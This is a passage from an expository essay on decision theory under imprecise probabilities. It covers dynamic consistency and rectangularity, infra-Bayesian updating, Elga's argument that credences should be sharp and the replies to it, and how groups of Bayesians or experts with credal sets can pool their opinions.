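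The enlargement also depends on the order in which the agent receives information. If the agent will first hear whether the ball is red, the original set is already rectangular, because the probability of red is 1/3, the probability of black given "not red" can be anything from 0 to 1, and the set contains every combination. An agent that wants rectangularity must therefore know in advance what it will learn and when, and it may need different sets for the same urn.

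Rectangularity adds no restriction when beliefs are specified one step at a time. When someone restocks the urn before every draw, for example, any belief about one draw can already be combined with any belief about the next. Epstein and Schneider's example is a random walk whose chance of moving up lies in a fixed interval at every step. This form suits many models in finance and also robust planning.

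Other decision rules face similar restrictions. In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) find that an agent with second-order probabilities can be both dynamically consistent and consequentialist only under a condition much like rectangularity. In *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023) study agents that choose consumption over time by working backwards. They derive a "generalized rectangularity" condition for these agents and show that adding the same utility to every outcome cannot change the agents' aversion to unknown odds.

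### Agents that foresee their reversals

An agent can instead keep Ellsberg's preferences and prior-by-prior updating, and plan for the fact that it will sometimes want to change its plan. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, calls such an agent *sophisticated*. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will choose at each later point and considers only the plans it will carry out. Economists usually describe this behavior as a game between an agent's earlier and later selves, but Siniscalchi derives it from one individual's preferences over whole decision trees, including preferences about when to receive information and when to commit.

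In the urn problem, a sophisticated agent knows that it will bet on red if it hears "not yellow". When yellow also pays the prize, and the prize is worth 1, it therefore values the problem at 1/3. If it could bind itself to black, or place the bet before the announcement, its lower probability of winning would be 2/3, so it would pay up to 1/3 for either option. Its behaviour is predictable and it correctly foresees its own choices, but it still loses by its own standard whenever it cannot commit, and it sometimes pays to avoid information.

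### Letting other branches count

The remaining possibility is to give up consequentialism and let what would have happened on yellow affect the choice between red and black. In 1993 Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a family of updating rules that do this. Each rule uses a fixed option g. After learning E, the agent ranks two options by its original ranking of the plans that pay what those options pay if E happens and what g pays otherwise. If g always pays the best possible outcome, this gives maximum-likelihood updating. The reversal under that rule occurs because the agent chooses between red and black as if it would have won on yellow, even when yellow pays nothing.

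Hanany and Klibanoff let the update depend on the decision problem the agent faces. The agent applies Bayes' rule to some of its distributions, chosen so that its plan remains best. When yellow pays the prize and the plan is to bet on black, the agent can keep the distributions with λ of at least 1/3, which give black a probability between 1/2 and 2/3 after the announcement. When yellow pays nothing and the plan is to bet on red, it can keep those with λ of at most 1/3, which give red a probability between 1/2 and 1.

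Hanany and Klibanoff use a hedge to show that the updated beliefs have to differ between the two versions. Without the hedge, the agent could keep only λ = 1/3 in both, which would make it indifferent between red and black and so willing to follow either plan. Now suppose the agent can also take a sure 0.6 if the ball is not yellow, where the prize is worth 1. Its best plans do not change. But to prefer red to the hedge after the announcement, it must give red at least 0.6 probability, and to prefer black, it must give black at least 0.6, and no single distribution does both.

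*Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) provides algorithms for such updates, so the method is practical. But two agents with the same credal set and the same evidence can end up with different sets because they had different bets available. An outsider therefore learns less about the urn from an updated set, since it also reflects what the agent had planned to do.

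### Affine measures

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may all be false, also lets other branches count, but it records them separately from the probabilities. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, made a dynamically consistent update one of the theory's first requirements. Its basic object is an *affine measure*, a pair (m, b). Here m is a probability distribution μ multiplied by a scale c ≥ 0, and b ≥ 0 is a constant called the offset. The value of an option f, with payoffs between 0 and 1, is

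m(f) + b = c · E_μ(f) + b.

An *infradistribution* is a set of affine measures that values each option by its worst member:

V(f) = min over (m, b) in the set of [ m(f) + b ].

The full definition adds some technical conditions, including that a sure 0 has value 0 and a sure 1 has value 1. A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0.

To update on an event E, the agent needs to know g, the payoffs it would have received if E had not happened. It first replaces each pair by

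(m, b) → ( m restricted to E, b + Σ m(s) · g(s) ), where the sum runs over states s outside E.

This update removes the probability outside E and adds the expected utility it would have brought to the offset, whereas Bayes' rule would discard that probability. The agent then rescales by subtracting N₀ from every offset and dividing everything by N₁ − N₀, where N₀ and N₁ are the values that the new set gives to a sure 0 and a sure 1. This requires N₁ − N₀ to be nonzero.

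The original plan survives because, before rescaling, the new value of f is

min over (m, b) of [ Σ in E of m(s)f(s) + Σ outside E of m(s)g(s) + b ],

which is exactly the old value of the plan that pays f if E happens and g otherwise. Rescaling changes the numbers but not their order. In the urn, every affine measure starts as the distribution (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ) with offset 0. The update on "not yellow" gives these results:

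| | Yellow pays nothing (g = 0) | Yellow pays the prize (g = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining weight on red and black | 1/3 and λ | 1/3 and λ |
| Offset | 0 | 2/3 − λ |
| Bet on red, before rescaling | 1/3 | min of 1 − λ, or 1/3 |
| Bet on black, before rescaling | min of λ, or 0 | 2/3 |
| N₀ and N₁ | 0 and 1/3 | 0 and 1 |
| Final values of red and black | 1 and 0 | 1/3 and 2/3 |

As planned, the agent bets on red when yellow pays nothing and on black when yellow pays the prize. The urn with no black balls no longer counts as heavily against black, because its yellow balls give it an offset of 2/3.

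Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a program that uses this update. Since the first step is linear, the program only has to track the corners of the set, which here are the affine measures for λ = 0 and λ = 2/3. They also point out that the update reduces to Bayes' rule for an agent with a single distribution. In that case, g adds the same amount to the value of every option, and rescaling removes it.

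With more than one distribution, g affects what the agent appears to learn. Take the coin that lands heads with chance 0.9 or 0.1, and an agent whose set includes every q from 0 to 1. After three heads, a bet on a fourth has value 0.1 if g = 0, as under prior-by-prior updating, but 0.9 if g = 1. The two cases differ only in the stakes in the branches that did not happen. *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* finds in another example that updates become extremely sensitive to outliers when the agent cares a lot about things that its earlier observations made unlikely.

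An agent that keeps to its plans also keeps any excessive caution in them. When yellow pays nothing, the updated value of a bet on red is 1, the same as that of a sure prize. The agent would pay nothing to exchange the bet for the sure prize, even though it has just learned that the ball is red or black and there may be twice as many black balls as red. It was also indifferent between the two plans at the start, because the worst urn for "win unless the ball is yellow" has no black balls, so both plans win only on red. Prior-by-prior updating would value the bet on red at 1/3 and the sure prize at 1.

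## Do imprecise beliefs make an agent exploitable?

An agent with a credal set can choose badly over a sequence of decisions even if it learns nothing between them. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) used a pair of bets to argue that a perfectly rational agent always has precise beliefs.

### Elga's two bets

A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Let H be the claim that the next object is toothpaste, and let p be its probability. Setting p at 54% seems no better than 18% or 91%, so it is natural to give a range, such as 10% to 80%. Someone offers you bet A and, once you have accepted or declined it, bet B. You know from the start that both offers are coming, and nothing that happens between them bears on H. Payoffs are in utility.

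| You take | H true | H false | Expected utility | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | −10 | 15 | 15 − 25p | −5 | 12.5 |
| B only | 15 | −10 | 25p − 10 | −7.5 | 10 |
| both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Elga's argument has seven steps:

1. A perfectly rational agent takes at least one of the bets, because taking both pays 5 for certain and refusing both pays nothing.
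2. Precise agents always do this. A is worth taking if p is below 0.6 and B is worth taking if p is above 0.4, so no value of p favours refusing both.
3. Anyone who thinks that rational agents can have imprecise beliefs owes an account of which choices those beliefs permit.
4. Rules that judge each bet separately permit the agent to refuse both.
5. Rules that fix exact betting odds avoid this but defeat the purpose of having a range. For example, an agent could bet as if p were the midpoint, 0.45. It would then value a ticket that pays 100 if H is true at exactly 45. But if the evidence is too thin to support a probability of exactly 45%, it is also too thin to support that price.
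6. Rules that tie the choice about B to the choice about A fail for other reasons.
7. Perfectly rational agents therefore have precise beliefs.

The fourth step applies to most of the usual rules. Maximality and E-admissibility permit refusing A, because A loses 5 on average if p is 0.8, and they permit refusing B, because B loses 7.5 on average if p is 0.1. Maximin requires both refusals if the agent considers each bet on its own. But if the agent chooses among the four rows of the table at once, all of these rules exclude "neither", because "both" is better under every distribution. The agent can end up with "neither" because it decides on one bet at a time.

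### Missing a gain and accepting a loss

An agent that refuses both bets forgoes a sure gain of 5 but loses nothing. Someone could take money from it, however, by offering the reverse of each bet. The reverse of A wins 10 if H is true and loses 15 otherwise, and the reverse of B loses 15 if H is true and wins 10 otherwise. Together they lose 5 for certain. But the reverse of A gains 5 on average if p is 0.8, and the reverse of B gains 7.5 on average if p is 0.1. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore permit the agent to accept both, one after the other.

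Whether imprecise beliefs make an agent exploitable depends on how it chooses when its distributions disagree. Bewley's agents decline in such cases, so they accept a trade only if every distribution favours it. A series of such trades has a positive expected value under every distribution, so it cannot produce a certain loss, at least if no evidence arrives along the way. However, these agents miss the gain of 5 on Elga's bets. An agent that accepts when its distributions disagree collects that gain but pays 5 to anyone who offers the reversed pair. To do well on both pairs, an agent has to consider the bets in each pair together.

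Some philosophers reject Elga's first step. *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (Bradley 2019) describes an earlier proposal by Bradley and Katie Steele that a decision rule is unacceptable if it obliges an agent to accept a sure loss, but not if it only permits one. Maximality passes this test. But anyone who defends maximality this way must also say that someone who cares only about money, and knows both bets are coming, can rationally turn down a sure gain of 5. Elga finds this implausible but admits he has no further argument against it.

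### Looking ahead

Another reply is that a sensible agent would predict its choice about B before deciding on A. Suppose it uses maximin:

- If it has taken A, then adding B guarantees 5, while refusing B leaves a lower expectation of −5. It will take B.
- If it has refused A, then taking B has a lower expectation of −7.5, while refusing B gives 0. It will refuse B.

The choice about A is therefore between 5 and 0, and the agent takes both bets. Sahlin and Weirich defended maximin against Elga in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Elga conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that his argument fails against the rule.

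Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga's first step does not follow from the ban on choosing an option that is worse in every state, because the agent never gets to choose between "both" and "neither". When it decides on A, its choice about B is still open. Chandler proposes a weaker principle, on which an agent must take at least one bet if it also knows its own credal set, is certain that its beliefs about H will not change, and is certain that it will remember its first choice and choose rationally the second time. A maximin agent satisfies this principle whatever its range for H. Agents that follow E-admissibility, maximality or interval dominance can still violate it, because these rules may permit either answer to B, in which case the agent cannot work out in advance what it will do. If Chandler is right, Elga's bets count against permissive decision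 rules and not against imprecise beliefs as such.

Maximin also has drawbacks. Elga points out that it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid information, as in the example of the two coins that match or differ. Bradley adds that maximin ranks every pair of options, although one reason for using credal sets was to represent agents that cannot compare some options. Elga's objection to the midpoint also seems to apply to maximin. If the probability of H ranges from 10% to 80%, a maximin agent would pay exactly 10 for the ticket that pays 100 if H is true, but the evidence supports that price no better than it supports the midpoint price of 45.

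Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects to any solution that relies on the agent predicting its own choices. Suppose someone offers to sell you, for 45 pence, a ticket that pays £1 if it rains in London at midday on some distant New Year's Day. You may waver and then decide on a whim, and with the same evidence and preferences you could easily have decided the other way. According to Mahtani, this instability is typical of imprecise belief. With a precise probability of 0.5, you would waver only at a price of exactly 50 pence, but with a range of 0.1 to 0.8, you would do so at any price between 10 and 80 pence. If you have refused A, deciding about B is equivalent to deciding whether to buy such a ticket for 40 pence. You therefore cannot know in advance what you will do about B, so you cannot use a prediction about B when deciding about A.

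This is a good objection to maximin as a description of how people choose. It is weaker against maximin as advice, because someone who follows the rule can predict their own choices. Mahtani similarly calls instability typical of imprecise belief rather than necessary, since a person could adopt a policy of always accepting in unclear cases.

Mahtani also criticizes Elga's conclusion. If having a precise probability guarantees stable betting, then nearly everyone is irrational in the everyday sense of being foolish, because refusing both bets is irrational in that sense. If precise probabilities do not guarantee stable betting, they do not explain why an agent should not refuse both bets.

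### Letting one choice constrain the next

The agent could instead let its decision about A limit what it may do about B. Elga considers three versions of this idea.

In one version, acting changes the agent's beliefs. Refusing A makes sense only if p is at least 0.6, so an agent that refuses A narrows its range for p to between 0.6 and 0.8, and then takes B. The problem is that its opinion changes without any new evidence. For example, if you are unsure whether it will rain and could reasonably wear either a poncho or a suede jacket, putting on the poncho would require you to become more confident that it will rain.

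In another version, the agent's beliefs stay the same, but when it refuses A it plans to take B, and then follows that plan. In the third version, the agent makes no plan but judges sequences of actions as well as single ones. It may refuse either A or B, but not both.

Elga raises the same objection to the last two proposals. Suppose Sally cares only about money and is offered B on two occasions, once after refusing A and once on its own. Her beliefs about H and the money she could win or lose are the same both times, yet these proposals let her refuse B only when it is offered on its own. Elga argues that if breaking a plan costs Sally no money, a rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. Defenders of *resolute choice*, the view that a rational agent can be bound by its earlier plans, reply that people who keep their plans satisfy their desires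 better overall. Maximin with foresight avoids the objection because it treats B differently only when the agent already holds A, which changes how B affects its total winnings.

The dispute is another form of the one about consequentialism, which requires an agent to ignore branches that did not happen. Sally can avoid refusing both bets if she still takes into account the bet she turned down when she considers B. This seems a small burden, since she only has to remember one earlier decision.

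### Choices with no definite status

In *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, Rinard (2015) denies that every action must be either permissible or impermissible. Rinard borrows from a theory of vague words, on which a statement is definitely true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the words precise. Likewise, an action is determinately permissible if every distribution in the set permits it, determinately impermissible if none does, and indeterminate otherwise. Refusing A is indeterminate because only values of p of at least 0.6 permit it, and refusing B is also indeterminate. Refusing both is determinately impermissible because no value of p permits it.

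This gives the verdict Elga wants without fixing exact odds, but the agent gets little guidance on either bet alone. Bradley also shows that the theory rules out the choices that first made credal sets attractive. Suppose you will draw two balls, with replacement, from Ellsberg's three-colour urn. Before either draw, you choose between betting on red and betting on black for the first ball, and then between red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow for the second. Each winning bet pays 1, and λ is the probability of black.

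| Pair of choices | Expected winnings |
|---|---|
| red, then black-or-yellow | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 |
| black, then black-or-yellow | λ + 2/3 |
| red, then red-or-yellow | 1/3 + (1 − λ) |

The top row is Ellsberg's pattern. The middle row is better than it if λ is above 1/3, and the bottom row is better if λ is below 1/3. All three tie at 1/3, but a slightly larger prize for black breaks the tie and makes Ellsberg's pattern determinately impermissible, even though many people would still choose red. Bradley finds the same problem in theories by Sarah Moss, whose agents usually stick with one distribution through a series of choices, and Rohan Sud, whose agents avoid first steps that could lead to a bad sequence. Maximin recommends Ellsberg's pattern here and also handles Elga's bets.

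Bradley suggests that defenders of the other theories could argue that only Elga's bets need to fit together, because they depend on the same event, while the two urn bets depend on different draws. Nobody in this exchange has a rule that handles both problems, leaves some options unranked and never makes an agent pay to avoid information.

### Is a best guess arbitrary?

Even if imprecise agents can avoid exploitation, precise agents avoid it with less effort, which seems to be a reason for an agent to settle on its best guess. DiGiovanni replies in *Should you go with your best guess?*, which draws on earlier writing with Jesse Clifton, that the best guess is often arbitrary. The main example is whether a pause in AI development would make an existential catastrophe less likely. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, or it might help less careful developers catch up. Someone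 who has studied the arguments may find no reason to prefer one way of weighing them over several others.

Averaging over the different weightings raises the same problem again, as it did with Ellsberg's urn. DiGiovanni points out that even equal weights depend on how you divide up the possibilities. In the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example, a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 unit long. The probability that a cube's side is at most 1/2 is 1/2 if you spread your belief evenly over side lengths, 1/4 if over face areas, and 1/8 if over volumes.

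The end points of a range are also arbitrary. DiGiovanni accepts this but argues that a range is still less arbitrary than a single number. That is plausible for maximality, where small changes to the end points affect only borderline choices, but less so for maximin, where one end point can determine the price of a bet.

Defenders of precision reply that a range discards information. They prefer to state a single estimate together with its *resilience*, meaning how much it would change with new evidence. Suppose you give every possible bias of a coin equal weight. Your probability of heads is 0.5 before any tosses and again after 25 heads in 50 tosses, but one more head would raise it to 0.67 in the first case and only to 0.51 in the second. Reporting "0.5, but easily moved" conveys both how little you know and where your estimate lies, while "between 0.2 and 0.8" conveys only how little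 you know.

DiGiovanni answers that suspending judgement differs from holding a shaky estimate, and that a small piece of evidence can reveal the difference, just as an added penny distinguishes indifference from inability to compare. If an open letter in favour of a pause grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000, someone who thought a pause exactly as likely to help as to harm should now favour it, but someone who had suspended judgement need not. The resilience reply is convincing for coins, where there is a natural estimate to report, but it does not help with the cubes, where the difficulty is finding the estimate. However, insensitivity to small improvements also makes each of Elga's bets optional, so an agent with this insensitivity needs a way to keep its choices consistent.

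Lewis, whom DiGiovanni quotes, points out that people who give precise forecasts on hard geopolitical questions do better than chance, and infers that precise guesses about which actions are best should also be better than nothing. DiGiovanni replies that giving a range is not the same as guessing at random, and that success with geopolitical questions may not carry over to the distant future. Both points are fair, but neither justifies using a range where forecasters have a good record.

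### The price of a wide set

*Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) argues that imprecise agents face an "Ambiguity Dilemma", in which a wider credal set represents ignorance better but leads to worse bets. The paper uses the coin-betting game in which imprecise players had earlier failed to beat a Bayesian with a flat prior.

Suppose a coin lands heads with chance 0.9, and a Bayesian and a player with imprecise beliefs have both seen eight heads in nine tosses. A ticket on heads costs 0.7, a ticket on tails costs 0.3, and the winning ticket pays 1. The Bayesian gives heads a probability of 0.82 and buys the heads ticket, which is the right choice. The imprecise player began with a very wide set of distributions, and its range for heads is still 0.08 to 0.98. Using a Hurwicz rule with a weight of 3/4 on the best case, it values the heads ticket at 0.06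 above its price and the tails ticket at 0.39 above, so it buys the tails ticket. A narrower initial set would have helped, but the player had no information to justify one.

DiGiovanni objects to such comparisons in general because an average over test problems depends on how much weight each problem gets. This objection is weak within this game, where the Bayesian did better overall, but it is stronger against the choice of a game that fits the Bayesian's assumptions.

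Peden and colleagues also tested a faster way to learn, called *Alpha Cut*. It discards any distribution that gave the evidence less than a fixed fraction (here 0.75) of the highest probability that any distribution in the set gave it. In the game, a player using Alpha Cut did no better than one using ordinary prior-by-prior updating. The version they tested cuts separately for heads and tails, and after the same nine tosses its lower probabilities are 0.74 for heads and 0.69 for tails. An agent that used these as buying prices would pay about 1.42 for two tickets that together pay exactly 1, so it would be certain to lose money, unlike the agent that turns down Elga's bets.

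## Is an agent with many priors the same as a group of Bayesians?

Philosophers often picture a credal set as a committee. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, each distribution is one member's opinion, and the committee as a whole represents what the agent believes. Much of the theory fits this picture. Under prior-by-prior updating, every member conditions on the same evidence. Bewley's agents prefer one option to another only if every member does. A maximin agent values each option as the member most pessimistic about it would, and that member may differ from option to option.

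Many results in the theory of groups of Bayesians are discouraging. These results count against agents with credal sets only if such agents are like groups in the relevant ways.

### Two Bayesians with different beliefs and values

In *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers* (1989), Teddy Seidenfeld, Jay Kadane and Mark Schervish asked whether two people who each maximise expected utility can form a group that does so too. Suppose Ann has distribution p₁ and utility function u₁, and Bob has p₂ and u₂. They choose among Anscombe-Aumann acts, which assign a lottery to each state. The group's ranking must satisfy a *weak Pareto condition*: if Ann and Bob both strictly prefer act f to act g, so does the group. It must also be Bayesian, meaning that it ranks acts by expected utility for some single pair (p₀, u₀).

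The theorem assumes that Ann and Bob have different probabilities and different utilities, and that they agree on the ranking of at least one pair of prizes. Under these conditions, the only group rankings that are both Bayesian and Paretian are Ann's own and Bob's own.

For example, suppose Ann and Bob own a firm together and could let a court ruling decide who runs it. Ann will take over if the ruling goes one way and Bob if it goes the other, and each thinks the ruling that puts them in charge is 90% likely. Compared with leaving things as they are, each values running the firm at 1 and having the other run it at −2. Both therefore value the arrangement at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 and want to go ahead. But the average of their utilities is −0.5 for either outcome, so by that measure the arrangement is worse than leaving things as they are, whatever probability is used. Giving one owner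 much more weight can avoid the conflict in this example, but the theorem implies that such weights fail in others.

Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, prove a more general result, and the main step is easy to follow in their version. If the group respects unanimity, then for every state s and outcome x,

p₀(s)u₀(x) = α p₁(s)u₁(x) + β p₂(s)u₂(x) + c(s),

where α and β are nonnegative and c(s) does not depend on the outcome. This extends a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi, which says that a group that respects unanimity about lotteries must add up its members' utilities with fixed weights. Summing over the states shows that u₀ is αu₁ + βu₂ plus a constant.

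Now take two outcomes x and y such that Ann prefers x and Bob is indifferent. Such outcomes exist because lotteries can balance what Bob gains against what he loses. Subtracting the equation for y from the equation for x leaves

p₀(s) · α[u₁(x) − u₁(y)] = α p₁(s) · [u₁(x) − u₁(y)] for every state s.

If α is positive, p₀ must equal p₁. The same argument, applied to outcomes that matter only to Bob, shows that p₀ must equal p₂ if β is positive. Since p₁ and p₂ differ, either α or β is 0, and the group's ranking depends on only one person's preferences. Each person's probabilities should settle bets on things that only that person cares about, but a Bayesian group has to use one distribution for all bets.

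Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish later let the value of a prize depend on the state. They found in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* that even then, a Bayesian compromise is possible only under very restrictive conditions.

### Sets of probability and utility pairs

They concluded that groups should not have to rank every pair of options. The preferences that Ann and Bob share form a partial ordering, which the pairs (p₁, u₁) and (p₂, u₂) together represent. Option f ranks above g exactly when f has the higher expected utility under both pairs. If a group may leave options unranked because its members disagree, it is hard to deny that one person with unsettled beliefs and values may do the same. In 1995 the three researchers published axioms for partial orderings of this kind. A set of probability and utility pairs represents such an ordering, whether it belongs to an individual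 or a group.

This proposal goes further than replacing one distribution with a credal set. If Ann and Bob's group had a single averaged utility function and a credal set containing both p₁ and p₂, it would still value their arrangement at −0.5 under every distribution in the set. Danan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If tastes differ in the way the proof requires and every member is precise, then a group that has one utility function and respects unanimity must be precise too, so the same impossibility returns. A set of pairs avoids this because it never combines Ann's probabilities with Bob's utilities. Unlike a credal set, it can't be filled in with averages, since the theorem leaves no acceptable pair between Ann's and Bob's.

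### Pooling probabilities

The problem is easier if the members share their values, or only want a joint forecast. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, describe three epidemiologists who give probabilities of 20%, 60% and 70% that polio will be eradicated by 2030. *Pooling* combines such opinions into one distribution. Let the weights w₁, …, wₙ be nonnegative and add up to 1. The *linear pool* is the weighted average

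p(s) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(s),

and the *logarithmic pool*, which philosophers usually call geometric, is the weighted product

p(s) = Π pᵢ(s)^wᵢ / Σ over states t of Π pᵢ(t)^wᵢ.

With equal weights, the epidemiologists' linear pool is 50% and their logarithmic pool is about 49%.

The two methods differ more when there are several events. In *Extending Bayesian Theory to Cooperative Groups*, Seidenfeld (2012) imagines two experts who must treat a patient who may have an allergy. Expert 1 gives probability 0.4 to the allergy (A) and 0.2 to some kind of weather in China (S). Expert 2 gives them 0.6 and 0.8, and both experts consider the events independent. The table adds the logarithmic pool to Seidenfeld's figures, with equal weights in both pools.

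| | A and S | A only | S only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Expert 2 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Linear pool | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under the linear pool, A and S each have probability 0.5, but the probability that both happen is 0.28, rather than the 0.25 it would be if they were independent. So under the pool, the weather is relevant to the allergy, even though the experts agree that it isn't.

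The linear pool also gives different answers depending on whether the experts learn S before or after pooling. If they condition on S first, their probabilities for A stay at 0.4 and 0.6, and the average is 0.5. If they pool first and then condition, the probability of A is 0.28/0.5 = 0.56. Conditioning the pool shifts weight towards Expert 2, who thought S four times as likely as Expert 1 did. The logarithmic pool gives 0.5 in either order.

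But the logarithmic pool depends on how finely one divides up the possibilities. Suppose two experts each give an event probability 0.5. One gives the two remaining outcomes 0.4 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.4. Their pool gives the event a probability of 0.56 rather than 0.5. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, cite a theorem showing that, if there are at least three disjoint events, only linear pools make the group's probability for an event depend solely on the members' probabilities for that event.

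### Keeping the whole set

A group can instead keep all its members' distributions. Stewart and Ojea Quintana use the convex set that these distributions generate. In the allergy example, the probability of A then ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 both before and after the group learns S, even though A and S are dependent under some distributions in the set, including the linear pool. In *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, they show that this method gives the same result whether the group updates before or after combining its opinions, and that no way of pooling to a single distribution is as versatile.

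Seidenfeld argues for keeping only the experts' own distributions, without their mixtures. He supports this with a choice between three treatments. T1 works if the patient has no allergy, and T2 works if the patient has one. T3 means giving up 0.01 to find out the weather in China, then using T2 if S, a statement about that weather, is true and T1 if it is false.

| Treatment | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
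|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| T2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| T3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

T3 has the highest expected utility under the linear pool, although neither expert would choose it. Yet no single alternative is better than T3 according to both experts, so T3 is permissible under maximality. Seidenfeld proposes that a team should reject whatever every member would reject, which is E-admissibility applied to the members' distributions alone. If the set were convex, it would contain the linear pool, so T3 would be E-admissible. Seidenfeld's theory therefore does not require convexity, and any two different sets lead to different choices in some problem.

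T3 is more defensible than it looks. Someone outside the team might reason that if S is true, Expert 2 forecast the weather better and may also judge the allergy better. Maximin also recommends T3, even with only the two original distributions, because T3 guarantees an expected utility of 0.55. The case against T3 therefore depends on assuming that the team should accept the experts' shared belief in independence, and on using a decision rule that respects that belief.

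Researchers used a set of opinions to assign treatments in a clinical trial that Kadane described in 1996. Five experts gave their opinions on two drugs for controlling blood pressure during open-heart surgery, for 16 types of patient. After each result, the researchers updated all five opinions. If the updated opinions all favoured one drug for the next patient, the patient received it. Otherwise, neither drug went against a unanimous judgement, so the researchers chose the one that would make the trial more informative, for instance by balancing the numbers in each group.

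### Groups whose members are imprecise

A range has the drawback that it ignores how many people hold each view. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2011), in *Aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, point out that nine experts who say 0.4 and one who says 0.1 produce the same range as nine who say 0.1 and one who says 0.4. They consider a decision maker who consults several experts with the same utility function. Each expert i has a credal set Cᵢ and follows maximin, as does the decision maker. Their answer is to use a set Λ of possible weightings of the experts, which gives the decision maker the credal set

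C₀ = { Σ λᵢpᵢ : λ in Λ, and each pᵢ in Cᵢ }.

Suppose each of the ten experts can have a weight between 0.05 and 0.15. The first panel's range is then 0.355 to 0.385, and the second's is 0.115 to 0.145. If Λ contains a single weighting, the decision maker adds no caution of their own. If Λ contains every weighting, C₀ is the convex hull of all the experts' sets, the smallest convex set that contains them.

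The decision maker does not even need to know the experts' sets. Write Vᵢ(f) for the lower expected utility that expert i reports for an option f. The decision maker's own value is then

V₀(f) = min over λ in Λ of Σ λᵢVᵢ(f).

The axiom behind this result is stronger than unanimity. If every expert values f at least as highly as some weighted average of their values for other options, the decision maker must do so too. Crès and colleagues explain the need for it with an example of two experts. One thinks state 1 is at least as likely as state 2, and the other thinks the reverse. If the decision maker keeps only the distributions that both allow, the only one left gives each state probability 1/2. This respects unanimity, but it leaves the decision maker with no uncertainty about the odds even though both experts were uncertain.

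Whether that is a mistake depends on what the experts' sets mean. If the first expert has proved that state 1 has probability at least 1/2, and the second has proved that it has probability at most 1/2, then 1/2 is the right answer. If the sets are cautious opinions based on the same evidence, that answer is much harder to defend. *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions* (Hill 2018) shows that ordinary unanimity is enough to derive the formula with Λ if the same rule applies to all possible expert opinions and the value it gives each option depends only on the experts' values for that option.

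Danan and colleagues allow the members' utilities to differ as well. In their setting, both the members and the group rank options by unanimity over a credal set, as Bewley's agents do. Suppose France gives a 10–50% probability that a European climate policy will still allow 4°C of warming, and Britain gives 40–60%. If the group respects every unanimous preference, its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' functions, and its credal set P₀ must satisfy

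P₀ ⊆ the intersection of Pᵢ over all members i with positive weight.

The European Commission must therefore use probabilities between 40% and 50%. Imprecision makes agreement possible here, since members with different sets can still have distributions in common. But if a member with any weight has only a single distribution, the group must use that one. If France's range were 10–30%, the two countries would have no distribution in common, and the Commission could satisfy the condition only by ignoring one of them.

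Danan and colleagues therefore also consider a weaker condition, which requires the group to follow unanimous preferences only between options whose possible outcomes all members value alike. This excludes *spurious unanimity*, where people agree on an option because differences in their beliefs cancel out differences in their values, as Ann and Bob did about the firm. The group's set then only has to satisfy

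P₀ ⊆ the convex hull of the union of all the Pᵢ.

The Commission may use any probabilities between 10% and 60%, with either of the French ranges. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) describes an earlier proposal by Brunnermeier and colleagues that uses the whole convex hull, on the grounds that biases may have distorted each person's beliefs.

This limits how large the group's set may be but not how small. The Commission could adopt exactly 60%, although that is outside France's range and at the top of Britain's. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, add a lower limit by also counting people who decline to judge. They require that if all members value the possible outcomes alike and none considers f at least as good as g, the group must not consider f at least as good either. As a result, whenever one distribution is picked from each member's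 set, the group's set must contain some weighted average of them. With the original ranges, the Commission's set must include every probability from 40% to 50%. If France's range is 10–30%, the Commission's set must include at least one probability between 30% and 40%.

### Where the committee picture fails

The agent applies the same utility function with every distribution in its credal set, so the impossibility that Ann and Bob face does not arise. Among Bayesians who share a utility function, unanimity leads to a weighted average of their probability distributions. The agent could settle on such an average if it had grounds for choosing the weights, but it has none.

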